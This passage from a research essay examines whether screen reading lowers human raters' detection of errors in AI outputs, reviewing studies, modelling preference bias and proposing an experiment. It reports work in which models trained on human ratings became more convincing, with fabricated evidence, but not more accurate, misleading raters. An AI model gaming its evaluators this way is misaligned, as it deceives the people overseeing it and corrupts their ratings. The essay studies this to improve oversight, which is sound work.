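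After the model was trained on ratings of similar answers, people approved 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With training on general chatbot preferences, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, but proofreading researchers would call them missed errors, not false alarms. The medium was the same before and after training, so it can't have caused the increase.

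The untrained models often argued first for one answer and then for another, which made their errors easier to spot. The trained ones argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The models were small and are now old, but later work supports the idea that errors are harder to notice in smoother text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

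Asking a chatbot further questions doesn't always help users catch its errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people did tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Some who adopted the misinformation had at first hesitated and asked the chatbot about it, but were eventually persuaded. People who resisted it tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the answer. They might well have behaved the same way with a printed answer.

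Wen and colleagues gave raters only three minutes for the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) has roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters must have skimmed or searched, and they used the full three minutes. The time limit probably explains some of the wrong answers they approved even before the training, but it is unknown how many, because every rater had the same limit.

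Limiting how many statements people can check has a similar effect, even without a time limit. In *U-Lens* (2026), people prepare a model's long answer for a teammate and must choose which statements to check because they can't check them all. Readers will miss a false statement that looks too ordinary to check, whether they read on screen or on paper.

In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that annotators worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report's subject was even slightly outside their field. For example, someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning struggled to check a report on systems that retrieve documents before answering. Printing the report would not solve this problem, because the annotator would still lack the relevant knowledge.

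Length may matter too. In the same pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse as the session went on. They did not measure this decline, and without a paper group they couldn't tell whether screens made it worse.

### What happens when researchers change the interface

Experiments comparing on-screen interfaces show how much performance on a screen depends on design, though they can't show whether paper is better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to one of four formats for checking a model's solutions to school maths problems. Participants had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, find the wrong step.

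People succeeded 73.5% of the time with ordinary text, 80.6% when the interface showed one step at a time with coloured highlights, 82.5% when it presented the steps as simple code, and 85.6% when it drew them as a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the new formats. These gains of 7 to 12 percentage points are about as large as the screen's disadvantage in the modern proofreading experiments that favoured paper. Results for screens in general may therefore be a poor guide to a particular rating page.

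It is less clear which feature helped, because the new formats also kept the question in view and summarized its key numbers. The solutions had only four to seven steps, and nine out of ten in the pool contained an error, so the results may not apply to long reports that are mostly correct.

Krishna and colleagues compared scores for whole summaries with scores built from yes-or-no judgements of single clauses. With the clause-based scores, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale for summaries of stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles. Closer agreement doesn't mean that raters found more errors, because averaging many small judgements evens out random slips, and raters who all miss the same error still agree.

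Raters can save work by judging a random half of the clauses. Doing so changed the ranking of summaries only moderately, but it is riskier when errors are rare. If a summary contains a single error, each rater has an even chance of never seeing it, and three raters with independently chosen halves will all skip it one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that summaries at the time had many errors.

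Raters could also miss some errors when they review text in small units. A person who sees one sentence at a time can check each against a source, but may not notice that it contradicts one ten pages earlier. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences partly because reliable correct answers were easier to collect for them, not because raters find more errors that way.

In the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, highlighting the relevant sentences in the source made no clear difference to accuracy. Raters were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with them, whether a program or the researchers had chosen the sentences. With 100 judgements per condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The researchers' own highlights did save time on the first five clauses, where the typical time fell from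 116 to 60 seconds per clause. After that, raters knew the source well enough not to need highlights.

Highlights can also mislead. In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers in which the model had marked the facts it relied on. They took nearly 25% less time than with unmarked answers, but correctly judged only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 84% of the right ones. These figures don't show whether the highlights made people more trusting. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking the parts of an output that a model is unsure of, raises the danger that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked parts. A model that repeats a false claim with confidence will leave it unmarked.

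**Showing the verdict of an AI checker.** Jain and colleagues tested several versions of an AI assistant on the sentences where it was least confident. When raters saw only its search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

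Unaided raters from the same pool improved with practice, correctly judging 82.7% of the full set of sentences in a later round, up from 75.1%. In that round, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the version that showed everything made raters less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which reviews such work, notes that common remedies for misplaced trust, such as displaying a confidence score, often fail.

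Experts did benefit from seeing verdicts in the study by Huang and colleagues. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three rounds, in which they reviewed the reasoning of successively stronger AI checkers. In the first round, they corrected their answers on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the checker had got right. The checker misled them on four of the 23 claims that they had got right and it had got wrong, and they made no progress on the 16 that both had got wrong. However, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, since the study had no group that did so without help.

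### Does the evidence from paper and screens carry over?

Raters often read informational text, work under time limits, and scroll. Paper's advantage in comprehension is larger for informational text and probably under time pressure, and scrolling may add to it. But these results are about comprehension, and they apply to error detection only if noticing errors takes deeper understanding and reading on screen reduces that understanding. That assumption is reasonable for a contradiction between two parts of an argument, but much less so for a wrong date that a rater has to look up.

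There is little direct evidence on errors that depend on meaning, but it favours paper. Shibata's readers found fewer of these errors on an iPad than on paper, and in an earlier experiment, people who had to consult other documents also did worse on screen. Checking a model's output against its sources is fairly similar to that earlier task.

By contrast, hundreds of people in Köpper's experiments proofread as well on screen as on paper, though they were looking for surface errors. Students inspecting a 13,000-word software specification also found about as many defects with an on-screen tool as on paper. Experienced raters are used to screens and to the task, and Jain and colleagues saw improvement with practice, which suggests that results from beginners may not hold as they gain experience.

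Checking sources may matter more than whether people read the report on screen or on paper. Someone with a printed research report still has to look up its claims online. If reading a claim takes ten seconds and checking it takes ten minutes, printing the report changes the medium for less than 2% of the work. Printing also removes keyword search and the links from claims to sources.

The case for a screen effect is strongest when raters have to notice a problem from the text alone, for example when they have little time to spot a contradiction between two distant passages. There is little reason to expect an effect when raters fact-check one claim at a time. Most ratings of long outputs probably fall in between, because a rater has to notice that a claim looks doubtful before looking it up.

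### What a missed error does to a comparison

Even a real loss in error detection would affect preferences by only half as much. Suppose a rater compares two outputs that are equally good except that one contains a single error. If the rater notices the error, the other output wins. If not, the rater picks at random, and there are no false alarms. With a detection rate of *d*, the chance of preferring the faulty output is

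$$P(\text{wrong preference})=\frac{1-d}{2}$$

Based on Ziefle's detection rates, the estimated share of wrong preferences rises from 11% on paper to 13% on screen, at the sharper of the two screen settings tested. The estimate rises from 21% to 27% with Wharton-Michael's rates and doesn't change with Köpper's null result. All three experiments used planted surface errors. Shibata's approximate rates for meaning errors give an increase from 20% to 25%.

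If the loss is the same for every output, it mainly adds noise rather than favouring one output, so researchers need more comparisons to find out which is better. When preferences are otherwise close to even, the number they need grows roughly with 1/*d*², which means about 14% more comparisons with Ziefle's rates and nearly 60% more with Wharton-Michael's. Asking several raters also helps if they don't all miss the same errors. If three raters decide by majority and miss errors independently, a 27% rate of wrong preferences falls to 18%.

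A loss that depends on the output is a more serious problem. Suppose a short output and a long one each contain one error, and raters prefer whichever output they found fewer errors in, choosing at random if there is a tie. If they catch 60% of the errors in both, each output wins half the time. Now suppose that the screen lowers the detection rate for the long output to 50% and leaves the short one alone. The long output's chance of winning becomes

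$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.60-0.50}{2}=0.55$$

although it is no better. More raters make this worse, since a majority of three independent raters would choose the long output 57% of the time. The same calculation applies if the screen hides subtle errors more than obvious ones. A model that makes subtle errors would then look better than one that makes the same number of obvious ones.

Subtle errors would matter most in training. Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained on imperfect ratings can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. If screens made raters miss subtle errors in particular, training on their preferences could reward those errors. Raters would probably miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones on paper too, so an experiment would have to show that the difference in miss rates is larger on screen.

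### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment would have to vary the medium, the time limit and scrolling separately. People can't normally scroll on paper, so three versions of each output would be enough: printed pages, the same pages on a screen, and continuous text on the same screen. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the medium, and comparing the two screen versions would show the effect of scrolling. Half of the checking would be self-paced. The rest would have a limit of, say, three-quarters of the usual time for an output of that length, and raters would have to reach the end, so that they couldn't stay accurate by slowing down.

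The outputs could be about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 words long, with one planted meaning error per 500 words. Raters should be able to detect every error from the output alone, because web searches would put everyone on a screen. Suitable errors include totals that don't add up and conclusions that go beyond the evidence presented. Basing the errors on mistakes that models have really made, as Huang and colleagues did, would help keep them realistic. The longer outputs would contain contradictions between nearby passages and between distant ones, and every output would also contain misspellings for comparison.

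Each passage with a planted error should also have a correct version, which other raters would see in the same place. The researchers could then count false alarms on the same passages and tell whether people on screen notice fewer errors or only report fewer. Raters in every condition would report errors aloud by line number, so that marking tools made no difference. Models also make mistakes of their own, which would need to be kept separate from the planted errors, as *VArify* (2026) did in its study of an interface for checking answers about food science.

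*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of 32 people reviewing code. Similar recordings of raters working on screen could show whether a rater who missed an error never looked at the faulty line or read it and saw nothing wrong. Detection rates can't distinguish these cases. Hurried scrolling would mostly cause raters to miss errors in the first way.

The main obstacle is the number of raters needed. If detecting a 5-point gap between two separate groups takes about 180 readers per medium, then testing whether a time limit widens the gap by 5 points takes about 360 in each of four groups. Having each person check different outputs on both media would reduce these numbers considerably. The participants should be experienced raters working over several sessions, because a gap that disappears after the first afternoon would matter little to people who rate outputs every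 day.

Finally, after checking an output, each rater would choose between it and a shorter or longer one of equal quality with its own planted errors. These choices would show whether raters who miss an error pick at random, and whether raters choose longer outputs more often on screen than on paper. A separate study could compare screen and paper in ordinary work by giving one group the usual rating page, with search and links, and another group a printout, a pen and a computer for looking things up.
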